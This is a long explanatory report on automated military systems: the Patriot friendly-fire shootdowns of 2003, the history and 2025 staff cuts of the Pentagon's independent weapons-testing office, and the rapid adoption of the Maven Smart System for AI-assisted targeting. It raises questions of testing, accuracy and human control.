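Better records could have settled many of the cases, so Collins and Pinch go too far when they conclude that a "clean scientific kill" is impossible. Data recorders and prompt searches of the impact sites would have helped during the war. The physicists later wanted to compare the Army's classified scores with the videos, one Scud at a time. In 1994 the Pentagon replied that another independent review would add little. Postol and Lewis, who argue that Patriot did badly, have the stronger case on the published evidence, though nobody can give an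 exact success rate.

### The losses of 2003

The Army left the Gulf War with great confidence in Patriot. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on automatic mode, and argued the point with the developers of the system and its training, but did not persuade them. By his account, the Army then gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Near misses with friendly aircraft were reported in 1991, and similar incidents occurred in later operational tests.

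Early on 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar signals) flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no answer and fired. They killed the pilot and the navigator, named in the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) as Kevin Main and David Williams.

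The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry, which concluded that the battery's crew had followed the rules. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered models from around the world and were so broad that the Tornado's descent met them. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, though a power failure might have disabled that mode too.

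The battery was also badly informed because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It reached its headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, so nobody with a wider view of the airspace was well placed to correct it. The board also noted that whoever planned the Tornado's route home had not allowed for the Patriot batteries' positions.

Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before firing. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens, and the officer directing several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the computer fired. With no ballistic missile to hit,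 the Patriot's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 and the missile destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

A US fighter bombed a Patriot radar that was tracking it, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The Register (2004) quotes an account in which a Raytheon technician ran in and shouted "Don't shoot!" to stop a crew from firing.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 war. It found that the encrypted IFF mode had worked very poorly and that this was "not exactly a surprise", because it had also done so in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had ever gathered enough support to fix it. Friendly fire had also followed identification failures in Britain in 1939, but by 2003 the US military had known about the weakness for years.

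The board also found that air defence systems shared far less information than people assumed, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Its third criticism was that Patriot's largely automatic procedures were designed for heavy missile attacks and did not suit this war. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or about one in 20,000. Because it engaged only nine enemy missiles, those two mistakes made up nearly one in five of its 11 engagements. When real attacks are rare, a large share of even a good classifier's alarms will be false, and crews need to know this before they decide how far to trust it.

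### Why crews trusted the computer

After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane of the Army's air defence branch asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very bad at this kind of work. Operators who only watch a computer lose track of what is happening and get less practice at doing the job themselves, but they have to take over in the most difficult cases, with little time.

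Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they practised set drills more than judging doubtful tracks. The British board similarly found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had trained to recognize threats in general, with little practice at spotting false alarms. Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. AI targeting tools raise the same concern.

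After 1991, Patriot crews had little reason to doubt the computer. They had seen probable kills on their screens and heard their commanders praise the results, unlike the submarine captains who had watched their torpedoes fail. The inflated success rate of 1991 may therefore have contributed to the deaths in 2003, although nobody has shown a direct link.

Hawley has some stake in being right, because he is judging events he had predicted. But his paper dates from 1992, long before the shootdowns, and he recalls a technical specialist on the Army's investigation telling him that it had predicted everything that happened. He also cautions that such research can identify the kinds of mistakes people will make with an automated system, but not when or how often.

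### The case for firing quickly

The crews had good reasons to act fast. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and believed a missile was coming straight at them. If they had been right, waiting could have killed them. The British board found that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited, but the crew could not have known that. After the second shootdown, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had directed the batteries for not aborting the missile. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed the recommendation to hindsight.

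Patriot also did its main job in 2003, when its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Hawley himself thinks a heavy missile attack could overwhelm operators who insisted on approving every shot, and that trusting the computer too little can also be dangerous.

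Taking the firing decision away from the crews was not an easy solution. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Luckily, there were no more missiles to shoot down, but Hawley says the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, because crews often have no time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands.

Several of the other remedies would not have taken the crews any time. The Army could have narrowed the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile before the war. The British air commander who reviewed the inquiry wanted every aircraft to test its IFF with a ground station or other controller after take-off, and cockpits to warn of every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, and software, displays and training that would give operators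 more control.

After 2003, the Army began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not lengthened the training much and still moved people to other jobs before they became expert. In operational tests of new Patriot software, crews had the same kinds of incidents as in 2003, especially when testers departed from the script.

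## The Pentagon's independent weapons tester, 1983 to 2026

For most of the twentieth century, the US armed services themselves judged the weapons they wanted to buy, as the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance did with its own torpedo. In 1983 Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The director checks the services' tests and reports the results to Congress, and can delay a weapon and make its faults public, but cannot stop it. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to cut its civilian staff to 30. By the end of July 2026, the office had taken its annual reports off its public website.

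### Why Congress wanted its own tester

The M16 rifle did much to create the demand for independent testing. When American soldiers in Vietnam began using it in large numbers in the mid-1960s, it often jammed in combat, and some soldiers died beside rifles they had been trying to unjam. The Army had changed the gunpowder without properly testing it in the rifle, and had sent many soldiers to war without cleaning kits.

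In 1971 Congress required the Pentagon to report the results of operational tests. The deputy defence secretary then told each service to give this testing to a command separate from a weapon's developers and its eventual users, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. But these commands reported to the head of their own service, who usually wanted the weapon they were testing.

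Defence spending rose quickly in the early 1980s, and a bipartisan group of senators proposed a weapons tester who would not report to any of the services. Pentagon officials opposed this as an unnecessary extra layer. The Senate approved it 91 to 5, according to a letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

### What the director can do

Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the president appoints a civilian as director without regard to party, and the Senate must confirm the choice. The president can also dismiss the director but must tell Congress why. The director may see any record in the department, send observers to any operational test, and speak to the defence secretary without anyone's permission. Congress deleted a similar guarantee of access to the secretary in 1993 and restored much of it a year later.

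The services still run the tests. For a major program, the director must approve the test plan before testing begins, and afterwards reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable. A weapon is effective if ordinary units can accomplish their mission with it, and suitable if it is reliable, safe and easy enough to maintain that they can keep using it.

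The law also controls production. A service may first buy a small batch, partly for testing, in a stage called low-rate initial production. Under the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, a major program may not go beyond this stage until the first round of operational testing is complete. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, employees of the company that built the weapon may not run these tests, and a computer simulation alone does not count as one.

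The service has to finish the test, but a defence secretary can order full production even if the office reports that the weapon failed. The office cannot enforce its conclusions, as CNN reported in 2025. Its influence comes from its power to hold up a poor test plan, and from officials' discomfort at buying a weapon after Congress has read that it doesn't work. The director's annual report must also assess any waivers of testing requirements. Such waivers have since become an issue for military AI.

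### The Sergeant York gun

The new office's first prominent case was the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft weapon the Army wanted to protect its tanks. Ford Aerospace mounted two 40-millimetre guns on an old tank chassis and added a version of the F-16 fighter's radar. The Army hoped to save time by using existing parts, and it ordered production guns before the operational tests. But engineers had designed the radar for use in the air, and on the ground it had trouble distinguishing low, slow helicopters from trees. Press reports of a 1982 demonstration described the guns swinging towards the stand where officers were watching.

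Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger withheld money for more Sergeant York anti-aircraft guns until the Army had tested the weapon realistically. In the spring of 1985, crews in California used it to defend armoured vehicles in mock battles against aircraft and helicopters, and others fired it at drones in New Mexico. John Krings, a former test pilot, had just become the first director of the Pentagon's independent testing office, a post the Pentagon had taken more than a year to fill. He concluded that the gun was better than the Army's existing one in some respects, but that it broke down too often and did not protect the force effectively. Weinberger cancelled it in August 1985, after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion. Completing the program would have cost roughly $3 billion more.

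Krings was only partly responsible for the gun's cancellation. Journalists and members of Congress had been attacking it for years, and newer Soviet helicopters could fire missiles from about six kilometres away, beyond the gun's range of about four. Its supporters argued that Ford could fix the faults and that cancelling it would leave the tanks with older, weaker protection, as it did for several years. But the mock battles gave Weinberger evidence of how the gun performed in a fight, which he could not have got from a specification or a sales demonstration.

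### Burton and the Bradley

In the early 1980s James Burton, an Air Force colonel on the Pentagon's testing staff, proposed that the services shoot at their own equipment to learn what happened to people inside a vehicle when a weapon hit it. The Army's new Bradley became the main target. This aluminium-armoured vehicle carried infantry into battle along with fuel, ammunition and anti-tank missiles, any of which might burn or explode.

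Burton accused the Army's laboratory of avoiding this question. By his account, it fired Romanian rockets with smaller warheads than the Soviet ones the Bradley would face, put water in the fuel tanks, and removed the live ammunition. He demanded that the laboratory fire realistic weapons at fully loaded vehicles.

The laboratory's engineers reasonably objected that everyone knew a large anti-tank missile could destroy a lightly armoured vehicle. If a loaded Bradley blew up, they would lose an expensive test vehicle and might not be able to tell which part had failed first. They preferred to test components separately and combine the results in a computer model. But this method could miss the combined effect of burning fuel, exploding ammunition and armour fragments on the crew, which Burton wanted to measure. The Army needed both kinds of test because they measured different things.

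The Air Force tried to transfer Burton to Alaska, then dropped the plan after members of Congress objected. In 1986 it ordered him to Ohio, and he retired instead. The Army did test loaded vehicles, and later Bradleys had thicker armour and a lining to catch fragments. Most details of the dispute come from Burton's memoir, *The Pentagon Wars*, which HBO turned into a comedy film, so the laboratory's side is less well known.

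In November 1986 Congress required live-fire testing by law. Before a vehicle or aircraft enters full production, the service has to load it with its normal fuel and explosives and fire at it with the weapons it is expected to face in combat. The defence secretary can waive the full test if it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but has to tell Congress. The notes to the U.S. Code show that Congress made DOT&E responsible for these tests in 1994, though Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) gives the year as 1986.

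Burton had won the argument, but he was out of the Air Force before the law required his test. He had needed allies in Congress to keep his job long enough to make the case. After the law passed, testers who wanted a loaded vehicle could cite a legal requirement instead of risking their careers.

### The Predator in 2001

The Predator drone reached operational testing by a different route. In 1994 the Pentagon began a program called the advanced concept technology demonstration, which let military commands try nearly finished technology before anyone had settled its formal requirements. The Predator, among the first entries, was a slow, propeller-driven aircraft that could stay up for about 24 hours and send video to a crew on the ground. General Atomics won the contract in January 1994 and flew the aircraft that summer. A year later, a detachment was flying it from Albania to watch the war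 in Bosnia.

Commanders liked the Predator's video, and the Air Force took over the aircraft and began regular production in 1997. The demonstration had shown that the Predator was useful, but it had not required the spare parts, manuals, training and ice protection that a permanent fleet would need. The Air Force had to add these while units were flying the aircraft.

Ordinary crews did not put the Predator through its formal operational test until October 2000. In October 2001 the testing office, by then under Thomas Christie, concluded that the Predator was neither effective nor suitable. It performed well only in daylight and clear weather. It often lost its communication links in rain, did not locate targets accurately enough, could not keep watch for as long as the Air Force required and broke down too often.

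That same month, Predators carrying Hellfire missiles were flying over Afghanistan. The year before, an unarmed Predator had filmed a tall man in white robes whom intelligence officers believed to be Osama bin Laden, but nobody could strike in time. The Air Force then fitted the aircraft with missiles and test-fired them in early 2001. In December President George W. Bush told cadets that the Predator had faced sceptics before the war. "Now it is clear the military does not have enough unmanned vehicles," he said.

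The Pentagon did not ignore its tester when it decided to produce the Predator, because the tester's report came four years after regular production had begun. The aircraft's problems were real. By the end of 2001, the Air Force had lost about a third of the Predators it had received, many of them to weather, mechanical faults and mistakes by crews. In December 2002 an Iraqi fighter shot one down, which showed how vulnerable the aircraft was against an enemy with an air force.

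But the test measured the Predator against the Air Force's written requirements, including continuous coverage and operation in poor weather. Commanders in Afghanistan needed less. They wanted to watch a road or a house for hours, and later to hit what they saw there. The Taliban had few weapons that could reach the aircraft, the autumn skies were often clear, and a crash would kill no crew, so even an unreliable drone was much better than none. The test also did not cover the missiles, which turned a surveillance aircraft into one that could also attack.

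*Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015* (Grant, 2020) supports this explanation. Grant compared ten episodes in Air Force and Navy drone programs and found that the services tended to adopt a drone when it solved a military problem, filled a gap in what they could do and had steady funding. He classes the Predator as low-end and notes that the services mostly adopted simple drones, while more capable ones failed to enter service.

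The director's findings about the drone were correct, but the verdict "not effective" was a poor guide to whether a commander should use it. A statement of where the drone worked and where it failed would have been more useful. The Air Force later added a de-icing system and a better engine, which suggests that the weaknesses still mattered after the drone had proved its value. Neither the test nor its critics addressed the danger that people could misunderstand what they saw on clear video, as happened with a later drone in Kabul in 2021.

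There is a good case for using some equipment, such as the Predator, before it has passed its tests, and a good case against doing so with equipment like the M16, because a soldier whose rifle jams may have no other protection. Current law allows early use, but if the Pentagon sends a weapon to war before deciding on full production, the director has to report on it as soon as possible.

### The cuts of May 2025

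In a Department of Defense memo of 27 May 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, Hegseth told the office to keep only the work the law required, with 30 civilians and 15 military staff. Every senior civilian leader went on leave, and contractors had to stop work within seven days. Hegseth expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

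GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the office's civilian posts by unit. These are the posts that the office had permission to fill, not the number of people working in it. The totals are sums of the rows:

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
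| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Warren and Donald Norcross, Democrats on the Senate and House Armed Services Committees respectively, used a starting figure of 126 posts in their letter, which also came from GAO. The table probably leaves out 37 posts because it has no rows for the units that the reorganization abolished. Military Times reports that two directorates were eliminated, including one that dealt with policy and emerging technologies.

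Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that 106 of the 126 posts were filled. At the time of the cuts, a defence official gave a lower figure of 82 civilians and 12 military staff, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The official may have left out some staff whom GAO included. The cuts shrank the whole office by about half on the official's figures, and removed 76 per cent of its civilian posts on the letter's figures. Both sources put the number of remaining civilian posts at 30.

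By January 2026 the office had recovered to 45 posts, 36 per cent of the 126 and about half of the 89. The cyber unit had nearly all its posts again, but the land unit, which covers the Army's vehicles and guns, had five of its original 19.

### Fewer programs and less help

The list of programs whose testing the office oversees shrank by 35 per cent, from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025, after several years at 237 or more. If the office started with 126 civilian posts, it went from about two programs per post to nearly six in June 2025, and then to just under four. The true workload was heavier, because some of these posts are administrative.

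The staff cuts do not explain the whole fall. Military Times reports that some programs left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, while the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted only programs whose operational tests the office oversaw, and found a fall from 251 to 152 between May and July 2025 (*Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*). One program that dropped out was the Army's new standard rifle, the first wholly new one since the M16 family.

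Oversight of rapid-prototyping programs was weak even before the cuts. The Pentagon's middle tier of acquisition lets a service skip many of the usual steps to develop or field equipment within about five years. In the 2024 financial year, Congress gave the testing office $10.6 million to oversee more of these programs. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110. The law does not explicitly require the office to cover them, and the office's staff told GAO that the services might use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

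Losing contractors also did immediate harm. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre, managed the Pentagon's raw test data. When its work stopped, the office's staff lacked proper access to the data for about two months, while many of them were taking over programs from departed colleagues. Some also had less access to the secure rooms they needed for classified work.

The office also lost rank. Its deputy directors had held a grade roughly equal to a two-star general, which helped them in arguments with the officers running weapons programs. Mid-level staff took over the deputies' duties on top of their own jobs. The law still guaranteed the director access to any test, but using that access required people who could attend the test, understand the results and stand up to a general.

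GAO's interviews with staff are evidence that the cuts made mistakes more likely. Staff said they were overseeing more programs, some in fields they did not know well, and were especially short of expertise in electronic warfare. They feared that troops would receive weapons with unrecorded faults. They had a stake in getting colleagues back, but they were also best placed to know what they no longer had time to check.

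GAO found a risk, but no confirmed case, of a faulty weapon reaching troops because of the cuts. Its audit ended in June 2026, only 13 months after Hegseth's memo. Most weapons take years to develop, so a missed fault might not appear until much later. Even then, it may be hard to prove that a larger office would have found it.

### Can less testing make weapons arrive faster?

Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work and slowed the delivery of equipment. He had a point about duplication, since each service has its own test organization. In a November 2025 speech he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He was prepared to accept more failed or wasteful programs if troops got what they needed before a war. That month he ordered the department to reduce test oversight and simplify its requirements.

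Slow delivery is a real problem. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) reports that the average expected time for 79 major programs to deliver a first usable version is about 12 years, up from an average of 10 in 2019. Programs often blame delays on problems that emerged in testing.

GAO thinks testing usually reveals a program's problems rather than causing them. Programs begin with optimistic assumptions about how a weapon will perform, and testing shows late in development that these were wrong. Skipping the test would save time but leave the fault in the weapon. That could increase the operational risk that Hegseth wanted to reduce, because soldiers would then discover the fault in combat.

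GAO recommended bringing testers in earlier. They would help plan a program from the start, test each version as engineers improved it, and keep asking soldiers for feedback. They would also use digital twins, computer models that engineers update with data from the real system. Earlier testing would have helped with the Sergeant York, whose radar problems were cheaper to fix before production than after. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of the 13.

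Earlier testing requires people as well as computers. An office with fewer staff has to concentrate on the legally required final test, when changes are most expensive. The expected saving of $300 million is about 0.02 per cent of the $1.5 trillion defence budget that the administration proposed for 2027. That comparison does not show that every post was worth keeping, but avoiding one failure like the Sergeant York would save enough to fund many years of testing.

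### Congress and the missing reports

Congress responded by changing the law at the end of 2025. The defence secretary must now request enough money for the office to do its job, according to PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, an online copy of the statute. The director may again hire research centres such as the Institute for Defense Analyses, and the secretary must fund this work. Another amendment requires the director to ensure that operational testing supports the aims of the acquisition system, which could give more influence to officials who want faster tests.

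It is unclear how much these changes can achieve. The law had already said that the director "shall have sufficient professional staff", but this did not prevent the cuts. Congress also told the office to explain within 60 days how the reorganization had affected its work. The office had missed that deadline by May 2026 and was still analysing its staffing and workload in June.

POGO found that the office took the links to 25 years of annual reports off its public website on 30 July 2026. Official access to the reports now required a Common Access Card, an identity card for military staff and some civilians and contractors. Amy Henninger, by then the office's director, ordered the change, according to *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by the Ukrainian outlet Babel.

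Defense News reported that, according to a defence official, foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The danger is plausible, because facts that are harmless separately may reveal more together, and AI makes them easier to combine. But hiding the old reports did little to reduce it. POGO found that many of the files were still on the Pentagon's site on 17 August for anyone who knew the address, and POGO had posted its own copies.

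The Pentagon had kept test reports off its public website before. Christie, whose office had given the Predator its poor verdict, later explained the thinking to the Center for Public Integrity: "why advertise that our weapons don't work". But he wanted the reports back online so that the public could hold programs to account, and noted that the law lets the director put sensitive details in a classified version. The law also requires an unclassified version for Congress, and another statute requires the Pentagon to post such reports online.

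Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the cuts. Their letter of 12 August contained 26 questions, including what analysis had produced the $300 million estimate and whether weapons companies had helped decide which programs to drop from oversight. They asked for answers by 26 August. Without public reports, members of Congress can still demand test results, but outside engineers, journalists and soldiers' families have to rely on what those members choose to disclose.

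## Maven, from trial project to standard targeting system, 2017 to 2026

While the Pentagon's weapons testers were losing staff, other parts of the department were turning an AI system into the military's standard tool for choosing targets. Project Maven began in 2017 as a trial of software that looked for objects in drone video. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, helped American forces strike 13,000 targets during 38 days of war with Iran in 2026. That March, Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered officials to make the system a program of record by the end of September. The Pentagon has published very little about how often the system is wrong.

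### Searching drone video

American drones in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch properly. Analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days looking for tiny anomalies, according to the *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, submitted to Congress. Stanley had led Project Maven in the early 2020s. The project's engineers thought software could search the video and alert an analyst when something interesting appeared.

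The software used computer vision. Engineers trained a model on many images in which people had drawn labelled boxes around objects such as trucks. The model learned to draw similar boxes in new video and to give each a label and a confidence score. Someone had to set the threshold score at which the software would alert an analyst. Lowering the threshold finds more of the real objects but also produces more false alarms.

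Suppose the software examines 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. It finds 90 of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other vehicles, which makes 999 false alarms. About 92 per cent of its alerts are then wrong. The software is still useful if an analyst really examines each flagged vehicle, because that means looking at about 1,100 vehicles instead of 100,000.

Stanley told Congress that good detection was not enough. Analysts still had to switch between eight unconnected screens and copy what they found into PowerPoint slides. The Maven team sent engineers to work beside the people who would use the software, much as scientists and fighter controllers had worked together at Biggin Hill before the Second World War. The project grew from a detector into a system for managing the whole process of choosing and attacking a target.

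### From a detection to a proposed strike

The US software company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which puts drone video, satellite images, troop positions, supply records and other data on a shared map. Stanley demonstrated it publicly in March 2026, and DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* describes the steps. They are easiest to follow with an imaginary target, such as a truck carrying a missile launcher.

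Maven's software first marks the truck as an object of interest. An operator then selects it with a few mouse clicks, which records it as a detection and sends it into a workflow where other staff can see it. The operator's judgment that the truck deserves attention is the first human decision in the process.

Officers then decide whether to treat the truck as a target. If they do, Maven proposes courses of action and helps them compare the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it. Someone selects an option, and the staff can then begin arranging the strike in the same system. Stanley called doing all this in one place revolutionary.

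A person therefore makes at least three decisions: whether to record the detection, whether to pursue the target and how to attack it. American procedure also requires planners to check the no-strike list and estimate civilian casualties, but DefenseScoop does not say at what point these checks happen. A former senior defence official complained that viewers of the demonstration had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war.

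The number of human decisions doesn't reliably show how much control people have. An operator who sees a label, a score and a recommended weapon can approve all three in seconds. To disagree, the operator needs the original images, some knowledge of how the software fails, and time. Patriot crews in 2003 also had the authority to stop their computer, but their training had given them little practice at spotting its mistakes.

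In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, the same former official distinguished between two uses of Maven. Commanders can use it to share information and find possible targets, which people then review elsewhere, or to direct operations, including the attacks themselves. The official thought that becoming a program of record could move Maven towards the second use, and called that "a big deal".

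### How Maven spread

Around 2022 the Pentagon divided Project Maven. Most of it went to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which spreads the use of AI across the department. Some duties went to the under secretary for intelligence. The move was slow, and *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) reported in October 2022 that an official blamed Congress for the delay.

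NGA's share became a program of record in 2023, according to a Palantir press release that DefenseScoop quotes. That program, simply called Maven, supplied AI and cloud computing to CDAO's effort to connect the forces' sensors and weapons. The March 2026 order concerned the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that commanders use.

In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven platform. The platform would serve thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's limit to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

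A senior Pentagon official said in September that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). From 1 October, the Marine Corps offered accounts to authorized personnel at every level of the units it listed (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

The official user figures are hard to reconcile. In May, Stanley reported over 50,000 users and a fourfold increase since the Iran campaign began, but the total cannot have quadrupled to about that number if it was already 50,000 in January. He may have been counting only active users or people working on the campaign.

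Maven has also been replacing older systems. Stanley said it had taken over from "six, eight, ten" others used for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). With fewer systems, staff copy less data between screens and make fewer copying mistakes. But a commander who doubts what Maven shows has fewer independent systems to check it against, and would find it harder to do without Maven during repairs.

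Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, attributes Maven's success partly to its having "very little structure". She doubts it would have grown so fast as a program of record. Stanley similarly told Congress that traditional programs of record were built for scale but not for speed. Because of this informality, however, the services had not set up formal training or planned for enough computing power. Probasco thinks Maven's new status as a program of record was mainly a signal to the services to start doing such work. The Predator drone had followed a similar path into regular use.

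### Feinberg's memo

Feinberg signed the four-page memo on 9 March 2026. He gave officials almost two dozen tasks to finish by the end of the US government's financial year in September. He wrote that making Maven a program of record would give it stable funding, "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and create clear lines of accountability.

He also told the under secretary for research and engineering to change the timelines if any task would "negatively impact delivery of MSS capability to the warfighter". This was a sensible wartime precaution against an office move shutting down a system that commanders were using. But tests can also delay delivery. The passages that DefenseScoop published allow officials to postpone a task that interferes with delivery, but contain no instruction to pause delivery if a test goes badly.

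In the memo, Feinberg transferred the role of Maven's authorizing official from NGA to the research and engineering directorate. An authorizing official formally accepts the risk of running software on military networks, chiefly that an enemy will break into it or that it will fail, but does not certify that Maven identifies targets correctly. Feinberg also moved the system's administration from NGA to a program office in CDAO, within 30 days according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Makes Palantir’s Maven an Official Program of Record*, which relays a Reuters report. The Army would handle future contracts.

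The U.S. Department of War's *Colonel Melissa Solsbury*, an official biography of the Maven program's director, places that post within research and engineering too. One directorate therefore runs Maven, expands its use, accepts its security risks and can move its deadlines. Under the old arrangement, NGA was not fully independent either, because it administered the system it authorized, but it was at least separate from the office whose main job was to get more people to use Maven.

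The change could make it clearer who is responsible for a failure, since fewer organizations would be left to blame one another. The former senior official thought accountability had been missing and supported the broad plan, including a possible single manager for all the work of linking the forces' sensors and weapons, but worried that a rushed transition would leave security flaws. A single owner also has less reason to look for faults that would slow its own program.

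### Was it a program of record by the end of September?

Public statements don't make clear whether Maven has become a program of record. Some of the confusion comes from the memo, which journalists described both as making Maven a program of record and as ordering officials to make it one. A program of record requires a budget line and a responsible office, so these offer some clues.

DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) reports that the Pentagon planned to spend more than $240 million in the 2026 financial year on the budget program that includes Maven, and requested more than $2 billion for 2027, which Congress had yet to approve. More than $1.5 billion of the 2027 request was to expand access to Maven, exceeding the 2025 contract limit for the entire period through 2029. The Pentagon planned to request over $1.9 billion for the program in each of the following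 four years.

It was less clear which office would own Maven permanently. Feinberg had asked for a plan that would consider moving it to a new program office. In August an official said the department was still evaluating "programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). On 22 September, eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the change as something Feinberg had ordered.

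In October, *Palantir Technologies* (Prior, 2026), an article for investors, reported that the department had made the designation, but it gave no date and cited no official document. Vincent's reports on Maven that October and November do not mention whether the department had done so. The department may have completed the paperwork by the deadline, but the available evidence does not confirm this.

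By November it was also unclear to outsiders who ran the program, although Feinberg had promised clear lines of accountability in March. The Pentagon had appointed Colonel Solsbury as director by early August. In November an anonymous source said that she had left the post, and Pentagon spokespeople would not say who held it, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). CDAO had just become the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and its website now named only the office's head and his deputy.

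### What is public about accuracy

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from a Bloomberg report of February 2024. Soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. These figures are nearly three years old, and computer vision has improved since then. They also leave out false alarms, so they cannot show what share of Maven's alerts were correct.

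Maven's drop in performance in snow is probably the more lasting lesson. Models tend to do worse on scenes unlike those they learned from, and a single average score doesn't show this. A commander needs to know how Maven performs on the kinds of objects found in the next area of operations, in that season and against an enemy who uses camouflage and decoys. Testers could measure this in an operational test by hiding real vehicles on a range and having ordinary crews use Maven to search for them.

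In its budget documents for 2027, the Pentagon said the new money would "establish rigorous testing and evaluation standards". Feinberg had promised to ensure that such standards were used. The difference in wording suggests that, in the spring of 2026, officials were still creating at least some of the standards for a system already used in combat. Particular commands or contractors may nevertheless have tested Maven privately.

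When DefenseScoop asked about the transition, the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security, and Palantir referred questions back to the Pentagon. The former official pointed out that Hegseth was posting videos of strikes online at the time. Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew which vehicles Maven misses, and in what weather, would know how to hide its own vehicles. That reason is weaker for information about who tested the system, whether the testers were independent, and whether anyone has the power to stop its use.

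According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven. Language models are harder to test than computer vision models because each can do many tasks rather than one, and suppliers replace them often. Kane and Chaudhry worry that operators will be too willing to agree with a fluent recommendation that includes exact coordinates.

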